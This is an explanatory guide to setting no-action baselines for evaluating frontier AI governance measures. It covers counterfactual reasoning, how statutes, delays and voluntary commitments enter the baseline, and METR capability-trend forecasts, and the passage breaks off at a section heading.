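# How to set the no-action baseline when evaluating frontier AI governance measures

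## What a no-action scenario is and why the result depends on it

A no-action scenario is a forecast of the world in which a government, a company or a group of states does not adopt a particular measure. Evaluators need one because a measure's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Economists usually call the scenario a baseline, their general term for whatever they compare a policy against. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) defines the baseline in its guidelines for economic analysis as the best assessment of "the way the world would evolve absent the proposed regulation". British officials call it the counterfactual, which the *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, describes as "what would have happened in the absence of the policy". EPA wrote for pollution rules and the UK government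 for public programmes in general, so applying either definition to frontier AI is an analogy, and it fits better in some places than in others.

### Frontier AI and the measures that people assess

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their development. General-purpose models can do many kinds of tasks in many settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, is about these models.

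Which models count as frontier changes from year to year. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability alone, with no threshold for training compute (the amount of calculation used to make a model). Its definition also includes specialised models, agents and robots. A law needs a threshold that developers can check, and California set one in 2025 in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A state department must recommend each year whether to update that definition.

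Governments and companies try to govern this development in several ways. Licensing rules require a developer to get an authority's approval before, say, starting a very large training run. Transparency rules require developers to publish or report information. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's models or conduct. Export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips or models abroad, and treaties bind states to common limits.

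Voluntary commitments have no legal force. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by November 2025. These documents describe the tests and precautions the companies intend to apply as their models grow more capable. Voluntary practices can also become legal requirements. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

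### The effect formula

For any of these measures the basic calculation is the same:

effect = outcome with the measure − outcome without the measure

The general form comes from statistics. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) considers a unit u, such as a pupil or a plot of land, that can receive a treatment t or a control c. In AI policy, the unit would often be a country. Y_t(u) is the outcome if u receives the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome if u receives the control. The causal effect of t on u is Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

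The effect of a governance measure, such as a licensing rule, is always relative to a stated alternative, and a different alternative gives a different number.

A unit receives either t or c, so an observer can record only one of the two values. Holland calls this limit the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year gives the child's score after that programme, but no test can show what the same child would have scored after a year of the standard one.

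For a governance measure, the missing value depends on what the government decides. Before the decision both terms are forecasts. If the government adopts the measure, the first term becomes something people can count, while the outcome without the measure stays a forecast for good. (If the government rejects it, the position reverses, and the world with the measure is the one nobody observes.)

When there are many units, statisticians can get around the problem by giving the treatment t to some and the control c to others, then comparing the averages. This is hard to do for frontier AI because few companies train the most capable models, and a treaty that every state joined would leave no untreated group. Evaluators therefore usually have to forecast the no-action term, and the quality of the whole result depends on that forecast.

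### Why before-and-after comparison fails

A measure's effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, so comparing the year after a measure with the year before can be misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country starts to require a licence for every large training run. It has 50 AI incidents in the year before the rule and 60 in the year after, which makes the rule look useless or harmful. But suppose also that many more firms took up AI over the same period, and that there would have been 80 incidents without the rule. The rule's effect is then 60 − 80 = −20, meaning that it prevented 20 incidents even though the total rose by 10.

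The shortcut substitutes last year's 50 for the missing 80. Holland gives two conditions for such a substitution to be legitimate. The outcome without the treatment must not depend on when it is measured, which he calls temporal stability, and the earlier period must not itself change how the unit responds to the treatment, which he calls causal transience. A light switch more or less meets both conditions. If the room was dark a second ago and is bright now, few people would doubt that the switch caused the change. They would have reason to doubt it if the light had been flickering on and off all evening. Frontier AI is much closer to the flickering light. As one small indicator, the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled within 2025.

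EPA makes the same distinction for pollution rules. It says that comparing the world with and without a policy is quite different from comparing the world before and after it, and that a baseline is not a scenario in which current conditions stay the same. A before-and-after comparison can overstate or understate a policy's effect. In EPA's example, an industry is already declining or moving overseas, so both the costs and the benefits of regulating it will be smaller than in a stable industry. A before-and-after comparison would attribute to the rule a decline that would have happened anyway.

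The "before" is also hard to choose because firms that expect a rule may change their behaviour well before it binds them, as an earlier edition of the guidelines, EPA (2010), points out. If developers in the licence example had started postponing risky projects as soon as the bill appeared, the 50 incidents of the year before would already reflect part of the rule's effect.

The figure of 80 is still a forecast, and any error in it changes the estimated effect by the same amount. If the true number was 70, the rule prevented 10 incidents rather than 20, so a forecast about 14 percent too high doubled the apparent effect. If the true number was 60, the rule had no effect, and if it was 55, the rule caused five extra incidents. The smaller the effect is relative to the total, the more the same percentage error distorts the result. This is a particular problem when assessing a modest measure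 in a fast-growing field.

### Present conditions, no action, and a world without the activity

People often confuse present conditions, the no-action scenario and a world in which the activity never existed. Environmental law has had to distinguish them, and California's rules do so most explicitly.

Under the California Environmental Quality Act, a public agency must prepare an environmental impact report before it approves a project with significant effects. The California Code of Regulations' *Environmental Setting* defines the baseline for judging whether an effect is significant as the existing physical conditions, normally those when the agency gives notice of the report. The report must also cover a "no project" alternative. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Consideration and Discussion of Alternatives to the Proposed Project*, this analysis must describe what would reasonably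 be expected to happen if the agency refused approval, and it is not the baseline unless it is identical to existing conditions. If refusal would lead to predictable actions by others, such as a rival project, the report should discuss them. If refusal would not preserve the present environment, the agency may not invent "artificial assumptions" under which it would be preserved.

In California environmental law, "baseline" means present conditions, but in regulatory economics, and normally in the assessment of AI governance, it means the no-action scenario. Two evaluators can therefore both report a change "against the baseline" and mean different things.

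In a 1999 US federal appeals court case about relicensing a hydroelectric facility, conservation groups wanted the regulator to compare the new licence with the river basin as it would have been if nobody had ever built the projects. The court rejected this "theoretical reconstruction" and accepted existing conditions as the baseline, according to Aviation & Airport Development Law, a law-firm publication. The AI equivalent would be a world without frontier models. That comparison can help estimate the total harm from frontier AI, but no licensing rule now on offer would produce that world.

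If all the incidents in the licence example involve frontier AI, the same 60 incidents give three different results:

| Compared with | Incidents there | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 50 | +10 | The trend in incidents |
| The no-action scenario | 80 | −20 | The effect of the licence rule |
| A world without frontier AI | 0 | +60 | All harm of this kind from frontier AI |

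The figure of 50 would be a static baseline, which holds today's conditions constant. The figure of 80 comes from a dynamic baseline, which forecasts how conditions would change without the measure. Whittington, commenting on draft guidance for regulatory analysis, suggested the term "dynamic baseline" to replace a label that included the word "analytic", because "analytic" implies an uncontested technical answer and often there isn't one.

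That is also the best argument for static baselines. Anyone can check them, whereas an interested party can skew a forecast. According to Aviation & Airport Development Law, ConocoPhillips argued in a case that reached the California Supreme Court that the baseline for a refinery project should be the full capacity its permits allowed, even if the equipment was running below that level. With a baseline that high, the analysis could have shown no increase even if actual pollution rose. The court held to "real conditions on the ground". An agency that wanted its licence rule to look effective could similarly forecast 100 incidents without the rule when 80 were likely.

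California still allows forecasts in some cases. In *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority* (2013), a dispute over a rail line, the Supreme Court of California considered whether an agency could measure a project only against projected future conditions. The regulations now allow this if the agency shows, with substantial evidence, that using existing conditions would be misleading or uninformative to the public. This exception looks more like the usual case for frontier AI, because a snapshot of frontier models may be out of date before a rule takes effect, whereas a building project's surroundings may change slowly enough for a survey to stay roughly accurate until the work is finished. The requirement for substantial evidence carries over to AI, where it is harder to meet.

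### Choosing the outcome

The formula does not specify the outcome. Evaluators have to choose it before they forecast anything, because each outcome needs its own data and its own no-action figure. Choosing early also removes the temptation to wait for the results and pick whichever outcome makes the measure look best. EPA asks analysts to trace the path from a regulation to economic behaviour, then to changes in the environment, and then to effects on people. For a licence rule, the path would run from the licence to training decisions, then to the models that exist, and then to harm. The early steps are easier to count, but the rule is meant to affect the later ones.

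The number of models trained measures an early step. Counting models requires a definition of which ones to include, and the number trained with more than 10^26 operations may fall simply because developers stay just below that threshold.

Incidents are closer to what matters, but their definitions vary widely. The World Internet Conference includes any event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident", in the text that AGORA reproduces, is far narrower and covers, for example, a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. A country could have hundreds of incidents in a year under the first definition and none under the second. Incident counts also depend on reporting. A transparency duty can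 raise the number of recorded incidents while the number that occur stays flat or falls. Fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A measure's residual risk is the risk that remains once it is in force, including the incidents that still happen. In the licence example, 60 incidents still happen, and the measure's effect is the 20 it prevents. A measure can have a large effect and still leave a high residual risk, or the reverse. Some of the 60 may come from unapproved development, which is AI development that goes ahead without a permit or licence it needs, or without public funding that the developer sought or a government refused. How to treat unapproved development in the comparison is a separate decision.

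Many frontier AI measures aim to reduce the probability of a catastrophe. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident. For this outcome, even the first term of the formula can't be observed directly. Suppose a measure achieves a large reduction, cutting the yearly probability from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99 percent with the measure and 98 percent without it, so such a year is almost no evidence of whether the measure worked.

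Compliance cost, the money and time developers spend obeying a rule, also needs a no-action figure. That figure is seldom zero, because developers with voluntary frameworks already pay for some testing. EPA tells analysts to estimate costs and benefits from the same assumptions about the future. If an evaluator assumes that developers would have run certain safety tests anyway, the rule's costs should exclude those tests and its benefits should exclude any harm they prevent.

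## Deciding which laws and promises the scenario takes as given

A developer might run a safety test even without the new measure, because a state law already requires it or because the company promised a government it would. So before forecasting anything, an assessor has to decide which laws, draft laws and promises to include in the no-action scenario.

Which laws the scenario includes depends on whose decision is being assessed. "No action" means that one body declines to take one step, while everyone else carries on and responds as they predictably would (US environmental reviews also count such responses). If an agency is deciding how strictly to apply a statute, the scenario includes the statute, because the legislature has already passed it and the agency cannot undo that. The scenario excludes the statute, and any agency rule that would depend on it, when the legislature is still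 deciding whether to pass it.

A licence rule can have two no-action scenarios. A with-law baseline takes the enacted law as given and measures only what the rule adds to it, while a without-law baseline also removes the law and measures the effect of both together.

### Circular A-4

US federal agencies have instructions on this choice in Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules for the president. OMB issued the original in September 2003 and replaced it with *Circular No. A-4* (2023) in November 2023. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, report that the replacement applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and that OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text. The White House (2025) had required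 both steps by executive order.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 was still current in February 2026, when Cordes (2026) published *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The paper presents the case for revision that he first made as a peer reviewer of the 2023 draft. Citations of the circular should give the version's date, because analyses from 2024 may follow the 2023 revision.

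Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared the 2003 text with the 2023 draft and found that under both, agencies should forecast the world without the regulation, allowing for changes in markets, changes in other regulations, and how far companies comply with existing rules. The scenario therefore includes existing laws at the level of compliance agencies expect, which may be less than full.

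The 2003 and 2023 texts differ more on rules that largely repeat a statute. Some statutes are self-implementing, meaning they bind companies even if no agency writes a rule. In the 2003 text, OMB recommends a without-law baseline for a rule that restates such a statute. If the agency can separate the parts where it has discretion, it may use a with-law baseline for those parts. Hay and Xie judge the 2023 draft more favourable to the with-law baseline, but the final 2023 text, in the passage Whittington quotes, still allows one only in "rare cases", where the statute would take effect by itself or the agency has essentially no discretion. The return to the 2003 text probably changed little on this point. Under either version, an agency has to work out how much of its rule it was free to decide.

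There is a good argument for leaving the law out of the baseline. If a legislature passes a statute without estimating its effects, and the agency then takes the statute as given, nobody ever estimates those effects. An estimate that included them would not help the agency make its own choice, because it has no power to undo the statute, but voters and legislators may want one.

### The Better Regulation toolbox

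The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), which covers baselines in Tool #60. The Commission, which proposes EU laws, uses a "no-policy-change" scenario as its baseline. The scenario contains all relevant national, EU and global policies that the Commission expects to stay in force, including those that will have started by the time the new proposal takes effect. When the Commission prepares several initiatives together, each impact assessment should use the same baseline.

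The Commission may also include its own proposals in the baseline before the EU's legislators have adopted them. If the legislators are clearly heading for a substantially different outcome, the baseline should reflect that outcome instead. This makes sense as forecasting, but some proposals are never adopted. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the reform announced on 28 April 2026, the European Commission expects that it may withdraw some stalled proposals. An assessor who included a proposal that was later withdrawn would count reductions that never happened, and so understate what a new measure could do. Running the calculation both with and without the draft law is safer.

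Some EU laws require the Commission to adopt more detailed rules. Doing nothing would then be unlawful, but the Commission still wants a no-action scenario as a benchmark for comparing the options. This is reasonable, because the options' effects can be measured against a scenario even if no official could lawfully bring it about.

Laws with an expiry date are harder to handle. If a comprehensive evaluation has found the existing policy ineffective, the Commission advises letting it lapse in the baseline, unless there are clear political commitments to continue it for other reasons. If the evaluation has found the policy effective, it can continue in the baseline. The assessment should then usually include an option that explicitly repeals the policy, so that readers can see the effects of losing it.

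This confuses whether a policy works with whether legislators will renew it. An effective law can lapse because legislators are deadlocked, and a useless one can survive because it has political support. EPA (2017) treats expiry more simply, as part of the forecast. If a programme will end or change dramatically even without the proposed action, the baseline may need to differ from current conditions. EPA calls this less common, but it may become more common in Europe because the Commission's reform also promises greater use of sunset clauses (expiry dates).

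The reform took effect at once, but the European Commission is applying it gradually until it revises its guidelines and toolbox. In August 2026 it still listed Tool #60, in a chapter not marked as updated. Two parts of the reform are still likely to affect baselines. One is that the Commission wants the European Parliament and the Council of the EU to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments, which it says they do not do in practice. The natural comparison for an amendment is the Commission's original proposal, rather than current law or a world without the law.

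The other part concerns proposals too urgent for the normal procedure. For these, the Commission will publish a paper within three months that defines the problem, describes the approach and assesses the key impacts, with a cost-benefit analysis. The baseline is not listed separately, but a cost-benefit analysis needs one, so readers will have to look for it among the assumptions.

### Successive rules, step by step

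In *Specifying the Baseline in Benefit Cost Analysis*, Whittington complained that OMB never clearly explained which problem its various baselines were meant to solve. He tried to explain it with the example of a pollutant that is still unregulated. Emissions are rising, and the analyst has high, medium and low forecasts of how they would keep rising without regulation.

The regulator begins by capping emissions at their current level. If the analyst uses the medium forecast, the cap's effect in any year is the difference between that forecast and the cap. This difference grows every year because the forecast rises while the cap stays fixed.

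A year later the regulator considers a tighter cap. The analyst can compare the new cap with the old one or with the unregulated forecast. The second comparison includes the effect of the old cap plus the extra effect of the new one.

Whittington finds the same structure where a legislature sets a limit and an agency can choose to set a stricter one. Suppose a country would have 100 AI incidents a year without a statute, 70 with the statute alone, and 60 if an agency added a stricter rule.

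| Comparison | Calculation | Incidents prevented | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute against no statute | 100 − 70 | 30 | What did the legislature's decision change? |
| Statute and agency rule against statute alone | 70 − 60 | 10 | What does the agency's decision add? |
| Statute and agency rule against neither | 100 − 60 | 40 | What does the whole scheme achieve? |

If an agency reports 40 as the effect of its own rule, it also takes credit for the legislature's 30. But if it reports only 10, the public may think the whole scheme does very little. Whittington advises doing both analyses and showing them together. He also values multiple baselines as a check on analysts who pick the one that suits them.

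An agency has to measure costs against the same baseline as benefits. Suppose the statute costs developers $90 million a year and the agency's rule adds $60 million. The rule then costs $6 million for each incident it prevents (60 ÷ 10), and the whole scheme costs $3.75 million (150 ÷ 40). If the agency divides the rule's $60 million by the 40 incidents the whole scheme prevents, it gets $1.5 million, which makes the rule look four times as cost-effective as it is. Whittington warns against this kind of mismatch.

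Timing complicates the analysis when an agency issues an interim rule and later replaces it with a final one. If a statute and an agency's stricter rule start on the same day, an analyst can assess them together in advance, but an interim rule has already had some of its effect by the time the final rule arrives. Suppose there would be 100 incidents in the first year without any rule, the interim rule holds them to 70 that year, and the final rule brings them down to 60 from the second year. An analysis that begins in the second year leaves out the 30 incidents that the interim rule prevented in the first. To estimate what the final rule would have done from the beginning, the analyst has to use evidence of what happened under the interim rule, which means evaluating the past as well as forecasting.

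Whittington notes that in the 2023 circular, OMB also addressed regulations that follow non-binding guidance from the same agency. It asked for two baselines, one without the guidance and one with it. This may be the more useful case for frontier AI, because companies often adopt a practice before any law requires it.

### AI laws already on the books

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The no-action scenario includes these duties when the measure being evaluated is nearly any new EU measure, such as Commission guidance on how to fulfil them, but not when it is the AI Act itself.

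EU laws also matter outside Europe, because the largest developers sell in many countries. If a developer already writes a safety framework to satisfy the EU, California's SB 53 did not cause the developer to write it, though it may have caused the developer to publish it. An assessor in California who leaves EU law out of the baseline would credit SB 53 with both.

SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, its law on frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News (2026), in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*. Under the Commission's approach, the scenario includes the laws in force when the new measure begins. An assessor who studies a possible federal licence rule in October 2026 should therefore include the RAISE Act if the federal rule would start after the Act takes effect. Illinois's frontier law likewise enters the scenario from the day its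 duties bind developers.

Different state laws can cover the same developers. An assessor who takes California's SB 53 as given may find that the New York law adds little for developers that already comply with SB 53. That is the right answer for a New York legislator who wants to know what the state's own law changes, but it would mislead Congress if it were considering whether to remove both laws.

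### Repeals, pre-emption and delays

If the measure is a repeal, the no-action scenario keeps the law in place. This is easy to get backwards because people tend to picture no action as less regulation.

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, is the most important example for frontier AI in the United States. Suppose that state laws keep incidents at 70 a year and that there would be 100 without them. A federal act that removed the state laws without replacing them would cause 30 extra incidents a year. If the act also created a weaker national standard that held incidents at 85, it would cause 15 extra incidents a year compared with the no-action scenario, in which the state laws remain in force. A supporter could correctly calculate that the act prevents 15 incidents a year compared with having no AI law at all, but Congress would not face that choice, because the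 state laws already exist.

The assumption that the state laws will stay in force is still a forecast. Holland & Knight's *Trump's Second-Term Executive Orders (2025–2026)* summarises an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which the president directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order doesn't itself repeal them, but the task force is existing policy and belongs in the no-action scenario for any pre-emption act. If the assessor gives the litigation a 20 percent chance of striking down the state laws, expected incidents without the act are 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100 = 76, and the act without a national standard causes 24 extra incidents instead of 30. The assessor should report the 70 and the 100 beside the average, because neither outcome would produce 76 incidents.

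Official analysis of repeals may also become harder to find in the United States. The executive order that ended the 2023 circular included a ten-for-one rule and told OMB to guide agencies in identifying regulations to eliminate. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, a senior OMB official issued a memo in October 2025 that dropped regulatory analysis requirements and set short review periods for deregulatory rules, 14 days for those the administration considers facially unlawful and 28 for others. Where an agency publishes no analysis of a repeal, outside assessors will have to build the no-action scenario themselves. They can often start from the estimate the agency made when it adopted the rule, after checking how well companies complied.

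Delaying a law has the same effect as repealing it for a limited time. The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start for duties on many high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring, and August 2027 for AI inside certain regulated products. An amending law, the EU Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). These duties concern uses of AI more than frontier models themselves, but developers may build high-risk systems on frontier models.

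When the delay is the measure being assessed, the no-action scenario keeps the original dates. For the hiring systems, the two scenarios differ for 16 months. If the duties would have prevented three incidents a month, the delay allows 48 additional incidents. If only half the companies would have been ready to comply on time, the figure might be nearer 24. After December 2027 the duties apply in both scenarios, so any further difference has to come from lasting effects, such as systems that companies would never have sold under the earlier date.

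Money that companies have already spent preparing to comply is the same in both scenarios, so it doesn't count as a saving from a delay. OMB's 2023 draft asked for careful accounting of past compliance costs in such cases. Whittington objected that this could require agencies to produce a retrospective analysis as well as a forecast, a substantial change from earlier practice. His concern about the workload is fair, but without this accounting, estimates of a delay's savings will be too high.

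The baseline for any EU measure that comes after the delay includes the new dates, because they are law. An assessor in early 2026 had a harder choice because the delay was still only a proposal. Under Tool #60, the Commission could include it in the baseline.

### When a promise belongs in the scenario

A voluntary promise raises the same problem as a draft law, because it may or may not change what people do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

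A promise's lack of legal force is not by itself a reason to leave it out of the baseline. EPA counts guidance documents as policy actions, even though they lack the force of a regulation, because they still affect what firms and consumers decide. Legal force does make a promise more reliable. A company that puts its promise into a contract or licence condition risks a penalty for breaking it, so the assessor needs less other evidence that the company will keep it.

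For a voluntary promise, the assessor needs evidence that companies keep it. Under the accord, this would mean checking whether each signatory has appointed the auditor and set up the committee, and whether the auditor sees anything important. There can be little evidence of this a few weeks after the signing. The assessor also needs to know what each company did before the accord. If a signatory already had a board committee on AI risk, the committee stays in the no-action scenario whatever happens to the accord, because the accord did not create it.

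The hardest part is judging whether companies would keep the promise without the measure. If they keep it because customers or insurers expect it, a government's decision not to legislate changes little. They may also have made it to persuade the government that a law was unnecessary. Once the government drops the law, they lose part of their reason to keep the promise, though they may still keep it if they think a later government could revive the law.

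The licence example from the previous section shows how much depends on this. The country there would have 80 incidents without the licence rule and 60 with it. Add a voluntary promise that would prevent 10 of the 80 if every company kept it in full, and assume that the rule brings incidents to 60 whether or not the promise survives. If the promise is worthless, the rule prevents 20 incidents. If companies would keep it completely and for good, the rule prevents only 10. For cases in between, a rough estimate is:

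reduction to include = reduction if kept in full × share kept × chance of lasting

If 80 percent of the promise is kept and there is a 50 percent chance that it lasts, the reduction is 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. The no-action scenario then has 76 incidents, and the rule prevents 16. The formula has no separate term for legal force because legal force raises both the share kept and the chance of lasting. The chance of lasting is largely guesswork, so the result should also include the range of 10 to 20 incidents prevented.

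If the baseline counts voluntary promises, an industry could sign an accord whenever a law seemed likely and then argue that the law would add almost nothing. That is a good reason to give a new promise little weight until there is evidence that companies keep it. But leaving out every promise would credit a law with precautions that companies already take. If the two sides cannot agree on a baseline, Whittington suggests including one for each.

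The assessor may also want to evaluate the promise itself. For the White House accord, the no-action scenario is then one in which the companies never signed it but the AI Act and the state laws still apply. That scenario includes any controls those laws already require and whatever the six companies were doing before they signed. The assessor can credit the accord only with what the companies do beyond that.

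## Forecasting AI development without the measure

Deciding which laws and promises to take as given fixes the rules of the no-action scenario, but the scenario still has no numbers in it. To supply them, an assessor forecasts how many projects the measure would have covered in each year and how much harm each project would have caused:

baseline harm = covered projects × expected harm per project, added up over the years

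Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so a project with a 1 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm has an expected harm of 1 unit. The number of projects depends mostly on money and computing power. The harm per project depends on how capable the models are and on the safeguards developers would adopt voluntarily.

### The licence example over three years

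The licence example now covers three years instead of one and measures harm in units instead of counting incidents. Its figures are still invented. Without the rule, developers would carry out 10 covered runs in the first year, 13 in the second and 17 in the third, and each run would have 1 unit of expected harm. With the rule, expected harm over the three years is 19.2 units. This total allows for developers who train without a licence, as the next section explains.

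| Baseline | Calculation | Harm without the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | (10 + 10 + 10) × 1 | 30 | 10.8 |
| Dynamic | (10 + 13 + 17) × 1 | 40 | 20.8 |
| Dynamic, with voluntary safeguards | (10 + 13 + 17) × 0.8 | 32 | 12.8 |

The static baseline leaves out 3 extra runs in the second year and 7 in the third. Omitting their 10 units of expected harm cuts the rule's apparent effect almost in half. In the last row, developers adopt safeguards even without the rule, which lowers expected harm to 0.8 units a run, so the resulting 8-unit reduction isn't an effect of the rule.

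An analyst who ignored both the growth and the safeguards would report 10.8, which is fairly close to 12.8 only because the two mistakes happen to be in opposite directions. With faster growth or weaker safeguards, they would no longer cancel.

The last row also assumes that the total under the rule stays at 19.2, which is reasonable if the licence already requires the same safeguards and developers who avoid the rule would not adopt them. If the voluntary safeguards reduced harm by a fifth under the rule as well, the total would fall to 15.4 and the effect would be 16.6. The assessor has to apply the same assumptions about developers to the totals with and without the rule, except where the rule itself changes what they do.

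### How far ahead to forecast

The forecast has to run long enough to cover the rule's effects. Developers need time to apply for licences, a training run takes months, and harm from a model may come well after its release. If the forecast stops too early, it includes the cost of setting up the scheme but leaves out much of the benefit. The assessor also has to decide whether to count harm in the year of the training run or the year it happens. The licence example uses the year of the run, so harm from a model trained in the third year counts in full even if it happens in the fifth.

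The argument for a short horizon is that AI forecasts quickly become unreliable. How quickly depends on the trend the assessor extrapolates, and the best-known trend in AI capabilities shows how much assessors can disagree.

### Capability trends and the choice of data window

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model on each task several times, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people.

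When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January 2026, it gave doubling times for different periods. The time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every 196 days on data since 2019, every 131 days on data since 2023 and every 89 days on data since 2024. A doubling time converts to yearly growth as follows:

yearly growth factor = 2^(365 ÷ doubling time in days)

The last column of this table applies each rate to METR's January estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025.

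| Data since | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 48 times | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | about 330 times | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | about 5,000 times | 92 hours |

The highest forecast is nearly five times the lowest after one year and more than 100 times the lowest after three. A supporter of the licence rule could choose 89 days and an opponent 196, and both could correctly cite METR.

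There are reasonable arguments for each window. The data since 2024 come from models built with current methods, and if the methods have changed for good, older models are a poor guide. But a short window contains few models, so one unusually strong release near the end can change the trend substantially. The long window gives a steadier trend, though for its earliest models METR had to reuse estimates from its previous version. Even within a single window, the uncertainty is large. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is equivalent to growth of about 4.8 to 10.6 times a year.

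The growth estimate depends on the choice of tasks as well as the dates. METR's previous version gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new version gives 131 days, mainly because METR added, removed and corrected tasks. This change raises estimated yearly growth from a factor of 4.6 to 6.9. Long tasks have the weakest data. Of the 31 tasks that METR thinks would take a human eight hours or more, it had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

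METR then found that a penalty in its statistical model had made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, according to a March post on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). This is a small correction for a baseline, because a 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling and delays every forecast by about a month on the 89-day trend. In the same post, METR identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When METR left out its public tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to just over seven.

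Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons less than the estimated length of those horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. If the assessor expects harm to begin once models can do tasks of a particular length, the estimated date could therefore be off by about three and a half months on the fastest trend and nearly eight on the slowest. The reanalysis could not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

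### Newer figures

The January figures are no longer the latest evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update of 20 November, concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The four-month doubling time in the article refers to the earlier plot and is close to the 131 days in the table.

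According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and reported on 5 November that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, progress forecast to take three years on the old trend would take about 19 months.

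Putting 1.9 straight into a baseline for the whole industry would be a mistake, because the report covers one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also relays METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If it was, part of the acceleration comes from comparing with a slow period, which is the data-window problem again. Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

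METR thinks about 80 percent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it is very unsure of that number. If the estimate is roughly right, any rule that limits how developers use unreleased models internally would change the growth rate, so the assessor can't use the same trend for the scenarios with and without the rule.

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used these trends to forecast the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with 15 hours as the 20th percentile and 40 as the 80th. Within two months METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. The interval around METR's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to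 66 hours, so the estimate was weak evidence about any precise figure, and Cotra said she did not take it literally.

The old tasks could not have shown whether her forecast was right. In May METR added a warning to its online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. All the one-year forecasts in the table above, from 19 to 92 hours, are over that limit. An assessor who put any of them in a baseline in January would have needed harder tasks to check it.

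It seems best to calculate the baseline with several growth rates, name the central case before seeing the results, and replace the forecast every year. In a three-year assessment, the figures for the third year should carry much less weight in the decision than those for the first.

### Counting the projects a rule would cover

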